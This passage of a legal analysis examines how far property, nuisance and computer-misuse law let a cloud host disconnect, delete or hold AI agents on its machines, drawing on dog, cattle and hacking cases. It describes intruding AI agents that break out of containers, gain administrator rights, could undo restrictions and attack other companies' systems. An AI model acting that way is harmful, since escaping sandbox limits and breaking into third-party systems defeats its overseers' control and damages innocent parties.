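The explanation is in comment e to section 218. The drafters gave the possessor of a chattel no claim for harmless meddling, even for nominal damages. They thought the possessor already had enough protection from the "privilege to use reasonable force to protect his possession against even harmless interference". They give the example of a child who climbs on a large dog and pulls its ears. The dog's owner cannot sue if the dog is unhurt, but can presumably lift the child off.

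In *Glidden v. Szybiak*, a New Hampshire case in Open Casebook's *Trespass to Chattels*, a dog called Toby bit a small girl who had been playing with him. His owners argued that she could not recover damages because she had been trespassing against their dog. The court rejected the argument because nobody claimed that she had hurt Toby.

Sharkey calls self-help the "missing" third remedy, alongside damages and injunctions. Intel lost its lawsuit, but the court did not give Hamidi a right to have Intel deliver his emails, and Intel could keep trying to block them. Self-help was the only remedy it had left. A host can likewise have the right to keep an agent out but no right to a court order against it.

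So the threshold for self-help is lower than the threshold for a lawsuit, but this is easy to overstate, because much of what Intel did needed no privilege. Filtering incoming email interferes with nothing that belongs to the sender, just as installing soundproof glass (one of Sharkey's examples) does not interfere with a noisy neighbour's rights. A host likewise needs no privilege to close a port or drop a stranger's connection, but it does need a justification to erase a stranger's files, because that interferes with something the stranger may own.

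Comment e also allows only *reasonable* force. Destroying a month of somebody's research to remove an agent that is doing no harm would be hard to call reasonable. A host may therefore need very little justification to disconnect an agent, but much more to delete it.

American courts sometimes even expect owners to help themselves before they sue. The judge in *CompuServe* thought that reasonable technical measures "should be exhausted before legal action is proper". By the time eBay went to court, it had blocked more than 150 of the internet addresses Bidder's Edge was using. Sharkey suggests such efforts show that the owner takes the intrusion seriously, and that they also mark where its private property begins, which is often unclear online. A host that tried and failed to block an agent would probably look better in court than one that had done nothing.

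The law allows much less self-help over land, and American courts discourage landlords from changing the locks on their tenants. Sharkey considers whether this is because people fight over land. By contrast, a lender can repossess a car without going to court if it doesn't breach the peace. Suspending a container carries no risk of violence, but it can disrupt a hospital's booking system or a payroll run, so courts should probably consider more than whether the act is peaceful.

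English law may have a smaller gap between blocking and suing. Its equivalent wrong is trespass to goods, and writers disagree about whether deliberate interference must cause damage before the owner can sue.

### Destroying one thing to save another

Sections 260 to 263 of the Restatement cover harming other people's chattels for protective purposes. Judges had worked out the main ideas in disputes about dogs long before those sections existed.

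In *Lipe v. Blackwelder* (1887), a farmer had shot a dog trespassing in his wheat field. The Illinois Appellate Court said he had a right to protect the wheat, but left it to the jury to decide whether "less extreme measures" would have worked. In *Skog v. King*, the defendant shot and killed a dog at night while it was attacking his own. The court found that he had acted reasonably, but said that in daylight he might have had a duty to try separating the dogs first, because he could have seen more clearly what was happening.

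Judges also compared what the owner stood to lose with what the owner destroyed. An old American opinion in the case.law archive suggests that a man might reasonably shoot his neighbour's cat to save his chickens, but perhaps not his neighbour's valuable horse, even if that were the only way to save them. The Supreme Court of Alabama (1916) reviewed similar authority, which allowed a person to kill a dog only if it appeared necessary to protect people or more valuable property. The court concluded that no "iron rule" would fit every case.

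European law has comparable tests. In *Cresswell v Sirl* (1948), the English Court of Appeal asked whether a dog was attacking sheep or about to attack them again, and whether the man who shot it had, or could reasonably think he had, no practicable alternative. Section 228 of the German Civil Code allows a person to damage or destroy another person's thing to avert a danger it poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. Files are not physical things under that code, so a German court would have to apply the rule to the storage device or extend it to files by analogy.

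For a host, necessity is usually the most important part of these tests. If cutting a container's network connection would end the danger, the host does not need to delete the container, and it would struggle to defend the deletion whatever the files were worth. The comparison of values matters when every effective measure does serious damage. A person about to shoot a horse can see what it is, but a host usually has little idea what a container is worth. It knows what an hour of downtime costs its other customers, but it can't tell from the outside whether the agent is doing a trivial task or is three weeks into a drug-discovery project.

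This uncertainty favours measures that the host can reverse. Good logs and a few hours to read them are comparable to the daylight in *Skog*, because a host that has them has less excuse for a drastic step than one that finds its network already failing.

Section 77 of the Restatement, which covers force against people who intrude on property, protects an owner who reasonably but wrongly believed that force was necessary. It does not generally protect an owner who was wrong about whether the other person had a right to be there, unless that person caused the mistake. If courts applied the same distinction to software, a host could be excused for suspending an agent when throttling would have been enough, but not for treating a paying customer's authorised agent as an intruder. A host can avoid this problem with a contract that lets it act on what it reasonably determines.

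The question is also more complicated if the property that the host destroys was not the source of the danger. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a Minnesota case that Sharkey discusses, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. The shipowner was entitled to stay but had to pay for the damage. A host that wipes an innocent customer's database to remove an intruder from the same container might also have to pay. The host would reply that the customer, unlike the dock owner, helped create the danger by leaving an interface open to the intruder.

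### When an agent becomes a trespasser

This view assumes that the agent has no permission to be on the host's machines. A customer's agent starts with permission, so the host has to show that the agent exceeded it or that the permission ended.

An agent exceeds its permission if it breaks out of its container into the host's own systems or another customer's space. No ordinary hosting contract allows that, so the host does not have to withdraw permission before responding.

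Permission can also have unwritten limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. An English court accepted that anyone with an email address ordinarily consents to receiving emails, but held that this consent did not cover emails meant to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a host that agrees to accept network requests has not consented to a flood of them intended to bring the service down.

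In less obvious cases, the host should tell the customer or operator that it has withdrawn permission. CompuServe had posted a policy against bulk email and had asked Cyber Promotions to stop, which made it hard for Cyber Promotions to argue that it had permission to use the system.

A breach of the acceptable use policy does not automatically end permission to use the host's machines. Many contract terms are promises, and someone who breaks a promise owes compensation but may keep the right to use the service until the other side validly suspends or terminates it. A host that has promised 24 hours to fix a violation can't plausibly call the agent a trespasser after ten minutes and rely on property law instead, because that would make the promise meaningless. An emergency that the contract does not address might be different.

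Cases about tickets offer some guidance on what happens if a host withdraws permission when the contract does not allow it, though they concern land. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), the US Supreme Court held that a racecourse could turn away a man with a valid ticket, who could sue only for breach of contract. In *Hurst v Picture Theatres* (1915), the English Court of Appeal held that a customer could sue for assault after a cinema threw him out, wrongly believing he had not paid, because the cinema had no right to revoke his permission during the film. If these cases carry over to computing, an American host that wrongly evicts a customer still controls its machine but owes contract damages. An English host might also have committed a separate wrong by interfering with the customer's property.

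### The customer who has paid

A customer might object that none of this applies to paying customers. If its agent is using the eight processors it rented, it could argue, the host has lost only capacity that it sold.

This seems right for an agent that stays within its allotment. The customer paid for heavy use, and a host that sold more capacity than it has can't blame customers for using it. A rude or suspicious agent doesn't impair the machine either. In *Hamidi*, Intel's real objection was to what the messages said, and the court refused to treat that as an injury to the computers that carried them. A host that dislikes what a customer's agent is doing has the same difficulty.

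The objection is weaker if the agent does something that the customer's payment for eight processors does not permit. Customers on a shared machine compete for memory, storage access and network capacity, and an agent can slow the others' work without exceeding any limit in the contract. The host then has the kind of evidence that convinced the courts in *Thrifty-Tel* and *CompuServe*, where other customers could not use the service properly. It can also point to damage from malicious code or from tampering with the system that separates one customer from another.

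The objection is stronger still for a customer with a dedicated machine. If the host has handed over exclusive control, the customer may be the possessor that section 218 protects. A host that stopped the machine without a contractual right would then be interfering with a chattel in the customer's possession. Ordinary cloud contracts probably don't give the customer possession, because the host keeps the machines in its own building, moves programs between them and gives the customer access to a service. But some companies lease whole servers, and others provide only the building and electricity for servers that the customer owns.

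### Computer-misuse laws after Amazon v. Perplexity

A host doesn't have to prove a crime before it stops an agent on its own machine. Computer-misuse laws still matter, because they may give the host a claim that trespass does not, and because they restrict what the host can do on machines it doesn't own.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA. Its prohibitions include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and knowingly transmitting code and thereby intentionally causing unauthorised damage. Victims can sue in some circumstances, most commonly if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Congress defined loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so a host may be able to count staff time that it could not count under *Hamidi*.

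Authorisation is the hardest part of the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not exceed authorised access under the Act when he looked something up for a bribe. On that approach, a customer who misuses a rented machine has not necessarily accessed it illegally. The position changes once the host revokes access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company could not keep entering Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission.

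Amazon tried to use *Power Ventures* against an AI agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation after Amazon's cease-and-desist letter and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during the appeal.

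On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, so the assistant, as a tool, can't be the one accessing Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, through the user's own computer, and that Perplexity does not. They were also reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

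The decision is narrow. The judges said they were not deciding tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had shown enough loss. They also did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer. As in *Hamidi*, the owner failed to get a court order, but that did not give the other side a right to use the owner's computers.

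It is unclear how far the reasoning extends to agents on rented machines. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court ruled on the facts presented, which concerned a web browser. An agent in a cloud container contacts its target from the host's machine rather than the user's computer. If a customer told the agent what to do, the customer seems to be the one accessing the target. If a company runs the agent as a service on servers it rents, the company might be the one accessing it.

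Stray and intruding agents are a harder case. If the agent is only a tool and nobody aimed it at the computer it entered, it is hard to say who accessed that computer intentionally. OpenAI, for example, did not know that its agents were on Modal's machines. A June 2026 executive order, which Perez describes, tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, but it does not solve this problem. Trespass to chattels also requires intent, so a host might be unable to sue the operator under either theory. That should not stop the host from removing the agent, since dogs and horses had no unlawful intent either, and their owners had often just left a gate open.

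The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar structure. It criminalises trying to gain access that one knows is unauthorised, and knowingly doing an unauthorised act with intent to impair a computer or recklessness about impairing it. An act that may impair a computer can be authorised by someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may take place. This normally covers a host that suspends a container on its own machine. A host that erased a customer's files, knowing that its contract forbade this, might have a weaker claim to authority, although a prosecution seems unlikely.

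The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentional access without right, at least if the intruder gets past a security measure. Using an interface with no password, such as the one on Modal's machines, might not meet that condition, but breaking through the container's internal restrictions to gain administrator control probably would.

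Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear alongside McCarthy's analysis, accepts that server operators need to be able to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more control than they need. His warning seems to apply as much to a host's technical measures as to its lawsuits, since a customer can challenge those measures only after they take effect.

### Looking inside a customer's workload

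A host has to know what an agent is doing before it can decide whether to stop it. The host can measure processor use, memory use and traffic volume without reading anything the customer has written. Reading messages raises more serious legal questions, because federal law restricts intercepting electronic communications.

American law gives hosts that provide communication services fairly generous exceptions. Under the federal Wiretap Act, a provider's staff may intercept communications in the normal course of their work when this is a necessary incident to providing the service or to protecting the provider's rights or property. A separate rule lets providers record the origin and destination of traffic to operate the service or protect its users from abuse. The Stored Communications Act does not penalise a provider for authorising access to communications stored on its own service. These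 exceptions support a targeted inspection of a container that is overloading a machine much more strongly than they support reading every customer's data without a specific reason.

The Wiretap Act also has an exception that lets investigators working with the government monitor a "computer trespasser", such as an outsider who has broken in, with the consent of the computer's owner. The exception does not cover anyone the owner knows has an existing contract for access, so investigators cannot use it against the host's own customer, however badly the customer's agent behaves.

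A host may want to send what it finds to the company under attack, but the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits a provider that serves the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. One exception covers disclosures necessary to protect the provider's *own* rights or property. To help a victim, a host should therefore get the customer's consent if it can. It can more freely share technical details that reveal no contents, such as an attack's source address, with anyone other than a government body.

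In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows providers to intercept communications for purposes connected with operating their services. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A host usually handles the personal data in a customer's files on the customer's instructions, and it can't simply decide to read them for a new purpose. It has a better case for processing security logs that it keeps for itself. EU rules on the confidentiality of communications may restrict it further, depending on the service.

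Each of these regimes makes it easier to count an agent's requests than to read them. This suits a host worried about overload but is inconvenient when the evidence of an attack is in their contents.

### How far property law reaches each agent

If a customer orders its agent to flood the host's network, property law clearly entitles the host to throttle the agent or cut it off, even if their contract has no suspension clause. The agent is impairing the host's machines, and the customer's payment does not cover deliberate disruption. If the customer instead uses its own allotment to attack a hospital, trespass to chattels gives the host little help because the machines still work perfectly. The host would have to rely on its contract or on a right to stop harm to outsiders.

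The host can still protect an overloaded machine from a stray agent, because the overload is the same whatever the customer intended. But the host should find it easier to get help from a customer who never wanted the trouble. If a phone call would stop the agent in five minutes and the machines can cope for that long, a court might well find that suspension was unnecessary. Deletion would be very hard to justify, because the customer probably wants its files and the host can stop the agent without touching them.

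The property view is most useful against an intruding agent. The agent's operator has no contract to rely on and no permission from the host, so the host can disconnect the agent even if it is harmless. The privilege to destroy is narrower. If Modal had found OpenAI's agents on 9 July, it could have blocked their connections with little legal risk from OpenAI. To erase what they had stored, Modal would have needed a reason why blocking them was not enough.

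The intruder is running in a container that the customer has paid for, which complicates the host's right to act. The customer is unlikely to have a complaint against a host that removes only the intruder's processes. To stop the whole container, the host needs either the customer's consent or a danger serious enough to justify interrupting the customer's own program. A slow intruder that leaves the host's machines unharmed may not pose such a danger to the host, even while it is breaking into someone else's machines.

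## Stopping harm to outsiders: abatement of nuisance

If an agent attacks outsiders but leaves the host's machines unharmed, nuisance law may help the host more than trespass to chattels. Nuisance law deals with harm that starts on one person's property and reaches someone else, such as smoke, floodwater or overhanging branches. It has long allowed people to end some of that harm themselves without a court order, a remedy lawyers call abatement.

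The right to abate a nuisance belongs mainly to its victim, however, and here the victim is a third party with no connection to the host. It is also doubtful whether breaking into a computer over a network is a nuisance.

### Private and public nuisance

Open Casebook's *Nuisance* quotes the Restatement's definition of a private nuisance as a "nontrespassory invasion of another's interest in the private use and enjoyment of land". English law is similar. In *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court asks whether an activity or state of affairs unduly interferes with the use and enjoyment of the claimant's land.

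A public nuisance interferes unreasonably with something the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of a road. It is usually a crime as well as a civil wrong. Wactor's *Self-Help* explains that a private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering "particular damage". Most American courts require that harm to differ in kind, not just in degree, from everyone else's. For example, a blocked highway delays every driver, but a driver who loses money because of the delay may qualify.

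The right to abate follows roughly the same lines. A person whose land is affected may abate a private nuisance, and a person who suffers particular damage may abate a public one. *No Quixotry in Redress of Grievances* recounts that ordinary members of the public once had much more freedom to abate public nuisances, but American law no longer gives them that right. English judges were also wary of private abatement. In *Campbell Davys v Lloyd* (1901), Lord Justice Collins repeated an old warning that it often leads to "tumults and disorders".

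### The conditions for abatement

Whether a person must give notice before abating a nuisance depends largely on whether they have to enter someone else's land. In *Lemmon v Webb* (1894), a landowner cut the overhanging branches of his neighbour's trees without warning the neighbour. The English Court of Appeal treated the branches as a nuisance and held that he did not need to give notice, since he could cut them from his own side. The House of Lords agreed.

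The right to abate a nuisance also depends on whether it was caused by an act or by neglect. In *The Earl of Lonsdale v Nelson And Others* (1823), the defendants had entered the earl's manor to repair a decaying structure in a port. They lost, partly because they had not claimed that the repairs were urgent or that anyone had ignored a request to make them. Mr Justice Best thought that a victim could abate without notice a nuisance caused by a positive act, but that neglect normally called for notice unless lives or property were in immediate danger. California's code has a narrower version of this rule, which, according to the text in Justia's *Private Nuisances* (2010), requires reasonable notice if the nuisance results from a mere omission and the victim has to enter the wrongdoer's land to end it.

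Someone abating a nuisance must do no more damage than necessary. *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks* (Huang, 2014) collects American examples. A Californian who was entitled to trim his neighbour's branches and roots went too far when he cut down whole trees. But a Maryland court excused people who damaged a transformer while taking down a telephone pole, because any other way of removing the pole would have risked injuring someone.

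The English case *Roberts v Rose* (1865) adds an important rule for hosting. A person who can end a nuisance in two ways must choose the less harmful one, but must not use a method that wrongs an innocent third party, even if the alternative is harder on the wrongdoer.

Abatement is also meant for cases that cannot wait for a court or are too small to justify a lawsuit. In *Burton v Winters* (1993), a woman proved that her neighbours' garage stood partly on her land, by about 4.5 inches according to isurv's summary. A judge refused to order its removal. She then began her own campaign, which included building a wall in front of the garage, and eventually received a two-year sentence for contempt of court. Lord Justice Lloyd said the law allows self-redress "only in clear and simple cases, or in an emergency". Her case was neither, and demolishing the garage wall would have been wholly disproportionate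 to the harm. Any right she might have had ended when the judge refused the order.

American courts also penalise delay. A Texas landowner lost the privilege because he waited more than a year to destroy a leaking sewage line, and he could have gone to court in that time. But the courts don't always require an emergency. In *Herman v. Cardon* (1976), which Wactor discusses, a couple broke up 29.5 feet of kerb that the Arizona highway department had built across the access to their property. Nobody was in danger, but the state's Supreme Court accepted that people should not have to wait for a lawsuit over something that obstructs them every day.

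Even a person who satisfies these conditions takes a risk. Huang quotes an American court's warning that the abater "acts at his own peril" and bears all liability for going too far. In England, Lord Atkinson remarked in *Lagan Navigation Co v Lambeg Bleaching, Dyeing and Finishing Co Ltd* (1927) that the law does not favour abatement and that anyone who uses it loses the right to sue over the nuisance. According to isurv, an information service for surveyors, the bleaching company had cut away a canal bank after a flood to let the water escape. The House of Lords rejected its excuse that it was abating a nuisance.

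### Karnow's proposal

Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer, argued in *Strike and Counterstrike* (2003) that someone could use these rules to disable an attacking computer. He presented the argument at a security conference and later published it in a law journal.

Karnow began with how fast attacks spread. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a self-copying program known as Slammer or Sapphire doubled every 8.5 seconds. The program infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Karnow estimated that a lawsuit took one or two years to reach judgment. Some engineers therefore wanted software that would trace an attack to its source and shut that machine down automatically.

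Karnow thought self-defence was a weak justification, although it seemed the obvious one. The defender has to show that there was no adequate alternative, and with hindsight there is nearly always a software patch or firewall setting that would have worked. Microsoft, for example, had released the patch for Slammer six months before the attack. Karnow also anticipated the question of why a tool that can pinpoint the attacking machine can't just block that machine's traffic.

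Karnow thought nuisance law was a better fit because it expressly provides for self-help. California's code lets a person injured by a private nuisance remove, or if necessary destroy, the thing that constitutes it, as long as they don't breach the peace or do unnecessary injury. Sections 201 and 202 of the Restatement cover entering another person's land to abate private and public nuisances. Karnow cites a comment to section 201 that allows the abater to break down doors or smash locks if reasonably necessary, which would be much more disruptive than disabling a distant machine with a precisely aimed program.

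He admitted that he was stretching the word "nuisance", but he quoted a leading textbook's complaint that lawyers had already applied it to "everything from an alarming advertisement to a cockroach baked in a pie". He thought a virus sent out of malice was close enough to a nuisance, but copyright infringement was not, although record companies were also asking for permission to disable computers.

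Disabling someone's computer also looks like a crime under the federal CFAA. Karnow answered that the Act prohibits *unauthorised* access, and that the right of self-help under state law might supply the authorisation. In his conference outline, he added that the counterstrike should destroy no other data and interrupt no other machine, and that the defender should warn likely intruders in advance. He left open whether the defender could crash a server that has other users, as most of a host's machines do.

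### Objections to striking back

An attack may not come from where it seems to. Granick, in *strike back* (2004), points out that attackers can forge the source address of their traffic. Even a correct address often leads to a hijacked machine whose owner knows nothing about the attack. Huang finds that both skilled and unskilled attackers routinely hide behind other people's computers.

Such mistakes do happen. Chandler's *Technological Self-Help and Equality in Cyberspace* describes how MediaDefender, a company that disrupted illegal file sharing, apparently flooded the systems of Revision3, a legitimate producer of online television. Pirates had been using one of Revision3's servers without its knowledge. After Revision3 noticed and closed the server to outsiders, the flood began and took down the company's website and internal email. MediaDefender said this was unintentional. In another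 case, an unknown programmer released a worm that installed a security patch on vulnerable computers, but the worm overwhelmed some networks and delayed Air Canada flights.

There is also a case for allowing self-help. In December 2009 Google traced an attack to a server in Taiwan, gained access to it and discovered that the same operation was targeting at least 33 other companies. Huang argues that the legal uncertainty mostly deters responsible firms like Google, since criminals ignore it anyway. He wanted Congress to add a limited self-help privilege to the CFAA. Members of Congress introduced a similar bill in 2017 and 2019, but it did not pass.

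Huang notes that the CFAA contains no express defence for people who strike back. The law professor Eugene Volokh had already argued on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that the lack of an express defence doesn't rule one out. The federal assault statute doesn't mention self-defence either, yet federal courts allow it because judges recognised the defence long before legislatures wrote criminal codes. They have even let convicted felons, whom federal law bars from having guns, pick one up to fend off an imminent deadly attack. A court could therefore read defence of property into the CFAA.

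Orin Kerr disagreed. In Huang's summary, Kerr argued that hacking is not a traditional crime, so Congress did not write the Act against a background of accepted defences, and that Congress listed some other defences in the text. Volokh seems right that silence alone proves little. But Volokh conceded that a court might reject the defence for all computer break-ins, and a company that relies on it risks a federal conviction.

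Volokh was also less enthusiastic about striking back than his argument might suggest. He asked how a defender could know whether a hijacked machine belonged to a hospital or an emergency call centre, where disabling it might lead to deaths.

Chandler also worries that self-help can favor the strong. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, feared that if people could freely use private force, "the strong would give law to the weak". But Chandler wouldn't ban self-help, because weaker parties often can't afford a lawsuit. She proposes that courts explicitly ask whether a defensive technology narrows or widens the gap in power between the two sides. The internet lets one attacker automate an assault and coordinate thousands of machines, so she would let victims use comparable tools, while allowing injured bystanders to sue those victims for negligence. She would give less latitude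 to a party that is already stronger.

### When a host acts on its own machine

Most of this debate concerns a victim who accesses a stranger's computer, but a host that stops a container in its own data centre does not enter anyone else's system.

| Objection | Victim disabling a distant machine | Host stopping a container on its own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A forged address may hide the source | The host can usually identify the container, but may misread what it is doing |
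| Innocent owner | The owner of a hijacked machine loses the use of it | The customer may lose the use of its program and data |
| Computer-misuse laws | The victim needs access that the owner has not authorised | The host normally has authority over its own machine |
| Unequal power | The victim is often weaker than the attacker | The host is much stronger than most of its customers |

The host is like the landowner in *Lemmon*, who damaged someone else's tree but stayed on his own side of the boundary. The host also has a good answer to Karnow's difficult question, because it can block the traffic.

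The host can still misread the traffic. Companies pay security firms to attack their systems, and a test that the target requested may look identical to a crime from the host's side. If the customer says it has permission and the target has not complained, this is hardly one of Lord Justice Lloyd's clear and simple cases. The host could ask the target whether it agreed to the test, if asking would not disclose the customer's communications.

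The landowner in *Lemmon* was also protecting his own land, whereas a host would be protecting a stranger. If the victim asks the host for help, the host can argue that it is abating the nuisance on the victim's behalf. It can also argue that it risks liability itself. Stimmel Law's *Private Nuisance Land Law and Remedies* describes an American rule that a possessor of land may be liable for a nuisance there if it knows or should know of the condition and fails to take reasonable steps. It would be odd for the law to penalise a possessor both for ignoring a nuisance and for ending it. Finally, the law allows people to defend others, although Chandler notes that this defence protects the other person's bodily safety. It therefore fits an attack on a hospital's ventilators much better than the theft of a company's datasets.

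None of these arguments removes the harm to the customer. A court is unlikely to sympathise with a customer who ordered the attack or refuses to stop it. An innocent customer could rely on *Roberts v Rose* and argue that the host may not end a nuisance by wronging a third party. The host could again point to the open interface, and a customer who does nothing after hearing about the attack is hardly innocent. But the rule in *Roberts v Rose* is stricter than the typical hosting contract, which allows suspension even if the customer is innocent. If the host can cut off the attacker and leave the customer's own program running, it should.

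Chandler's test would also give a large host less latitude than a small victim, because a host can shut down a customer's business with one command and the customer can't respond in kind. But hundreds of cooperating agents have the kind of automated power that she wants defenders to be able to match. Her test could therefore support automatically limiting a container's traffic but count against automatically deleting the customer's account. Marinotti (2024), in *The Private Law of Self-Help*, argues that American private law lacks a coherent framework for self-help, and that automated action by large companies has made this gap more harmful.

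### Where the privilege ends

A host that stops an agent may find copies of it running at another company. The host can refuse their traffic and warn the other company, but it cannot safely use a password it found in the container to log in and shut them down. Nor should it send them a stop command through the agents' message channel, because that would issue instructions to other people's computers. Every objection to Karnow's proposal applies again here, including the possibility that the other machine runs something vital.

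The same limit applies to the customer's accounts elsewhere. If an agent holds a key to the customer's payment service, the host needs the consent of the customer or the payment company to cancel it, because that account is not on the host's machine. This is true even when cancelling the key may be the quickest way to prevent a theft.

Abatement means ending a nuisance, which doesn't obviously include gathering evidence about it. Hugging Face may have had good reasons to retrieve logs from the outside sandbox in July, but copying logs does not itself stop an attack. Hugging Face would have a better argument if it needed the logs to find out which of its passwords the agents still held.

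The privilege also ends once the danger has passed. Volokh notes that American law lets people use force to stop an attack but not to punish the attacker. Once a host has isolated a container, the attack from that container is over, and deleting its contents a week later looks like punishment or routine cleanup. Even if the host thinks the files themselves are dangerous, it had time to ask a court before deleting them.

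### Is a network attack a nuisance?

The argument so far assumes that the agent's conduct is a nuisance, and this assumption is its weakest part. Huang reports that courts have not applied nuisance law to computers, even though several scholars think it would suit unwanted electronic traffic better than trespass does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unsuccessfully urged the California courts to adopt the nuisance approach in the *Hamidi* litigation. The state's Supreme Court observed in that case that computers are personal property, not land.

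Private nuisance protects land, and many victims of a network attack have no land at stake. In England, the House of Lords confirmed in *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997) that only people with a legal interest in the affected land can sue for private nuisance. A company that runs its business on rented cloud servers does not own or lease the building that houses them. An attack that shut off the heating or locked the doors at the victim's office would interfere with the use of that land, but stealing files from a server three hundred miles away does not seem to.

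Karnow cites *Page County Appliance Center v. Honeywell*, a 1984 Iowa case in which radiation from a computer disturbed the televisions in a nearby appliance shop. This was a fairly traditional nuisance, since something physical crossed from one property to another and made the second less useful. The case gives little support to treating a stolen password as a nuisance.

Public nuisance doesn't require land, so it might cover more. An agent that floods a regional network until nobody can reach the emergency services looks a lot like a person who blocks a highway. A break-in at one company affects no right that the public shares, and break-ins at five hundred companies, one after another, may not either. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), a man had sent racially abusive packages to hundreds of people. The House of Lords held that this was not a public nuisance, because he had harmed separate individuals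 rather than the community as a whole.

Judges could extend the doctrine of nuisance. Goldberg (2024) notes in *On Being a Nuisance* that public nuisance is central to attempts to hold manufacturers, energy companies and internet platforms liable for billions in losses, and that scholars disagree about its legitimate scope. Nuisance would have one advantage over trespass and the CFAA. According to Wactor, liability can rest on negligence or on an unusually dangerous activity, so the victim of a stray agent might not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. Still, a host would be unwise to rely on an extension that no court has yet made.

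### Applying the conditions to Modal

Modal has not said when it learned of the intruding agents, so it helps to consider two possible dates: 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and 11 July, when they did.

The requirement of a real nuisance is the hardest to meet on either date. The agents were harming one company's computers and data, not its land, and they were not obstructing the public. Some of the compromised data could have affected other people, but *Rimmington* suggests that many separate injuries are not enough. A court that followed existing cases closely would probably stop here and decide the dispute under Modal's contract or its property rights. The remaining conditions would matter only if the court applied nuisance law by analogy.

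Modal did not need to enter another person's property, so *Lemmon* suggests that it could act without notice. But the customer had left an interface open, which is closer to neglect, and Mr Justice Best would have required notice for neglect except in an emergency. On 9 July Modal could reasonably have tried to reach the customer first. By 11 July waiting for an answer would have been hard to defend, though Modal could have sent a message while it cut the connection.

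Isolating the container would have ended its use against Hugging Face and preserved the files and logs, though it might have disrupted the customer's own program. Blocking only the connections to Hugging Face would have been less restrictive, but the agents could have relayed their traffic through another server. Suspending the container would have been easier to justify if the agents could have used their administrator rights to undo narrower restrictions.

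Modal probably had time to get an emergency court order between 9 and 11 July. But it did not know who operated the agents, and it hardly needed an order against the customer, who might have agreed to close the interface after one phone call. A court would probably not have blamed Modal for isolating the container first. Once the container was isolated, there was no emergency on Modal's machines, so Modal would have had ample time to ask the customer or a judge before erasing anything.

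## Holding an agent or its data until someone pays: distraint

A host that has suspended an agent usually still has the agent's files and saved state. If the agent did expensive damage, the host may want to keep them until somebody pays. Lawyers call this distraint, or distress, which means seizing and holding another person's property to secure payment of a debt or compensation. Unlike abatement, distraint does not depend on a continuing danger, because its purpose is to get money.

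### Straying cattle

The form of distraint closest to a host's situation is a medieval remedy called distress damage feasant. If a cow wandered into a neighbour's corn, the neighbour could impound the cow until its owner offered adequate compensation.

A neighbour could hold a cow only if it was on his land wrongfully and he caught it there. Once it had gone home, he could only sue. He could hold only the animal that did the damage, and only for that damage, so he could not take a second cow or use the first to collect an old debt. He had no right to hold it if it got in because he had neglected a fence he was supposed to maintain.

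Elliott's *A policy on vehicle immobilisation* (2009) includes a barrister's survey of the cases on distraint. In *Sorrell v Paget* (1950), a farmer shut a stray heifer in his barn. The heifer had done no damage, but the English Court of Appeal held that the threat to his tuberculin-tested herd was enough to justify distraint. The remedy does not extend to things in use. In *Collins v Rennison* (1754), the court rejected it as an excuse for shaking a ladder while someone was on it.

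An owner who disputed the claim could use replevin, a court procedure for recovering property. The owner gave security for the damage and got the cow back at once, and the court decided afterwards whether the neighbour had been entitled to take it. The neighbour therefore could not use the delay as leverage. In the United States, replevin is now a general way to recover specific goods, and a claimant who wants them before judgment often has to post a bond. In England, an owner would more likely seek an order under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, which also allows a court to return goods before trial.

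In 1971 Parliament abolished the old right over animals and gave occupiers a more detailed one over livestock. Section 7 of the Animals Act lets an occupier detain livestock that strays onto the land while nobody is in control of it. The right lapses after 48 hours unless the occupier has told the police and, if known, the owner. It also ends as soon as the owner offers enough to satisfy the claim. While holding the animals, the occupier must feed and water them and is liable for any harm to them caused by carelessness. After 14 days the occupier may sell them at a market or public auction, unless a lawsuit about them is pending, but must hand over any surplus if the owner claims it.

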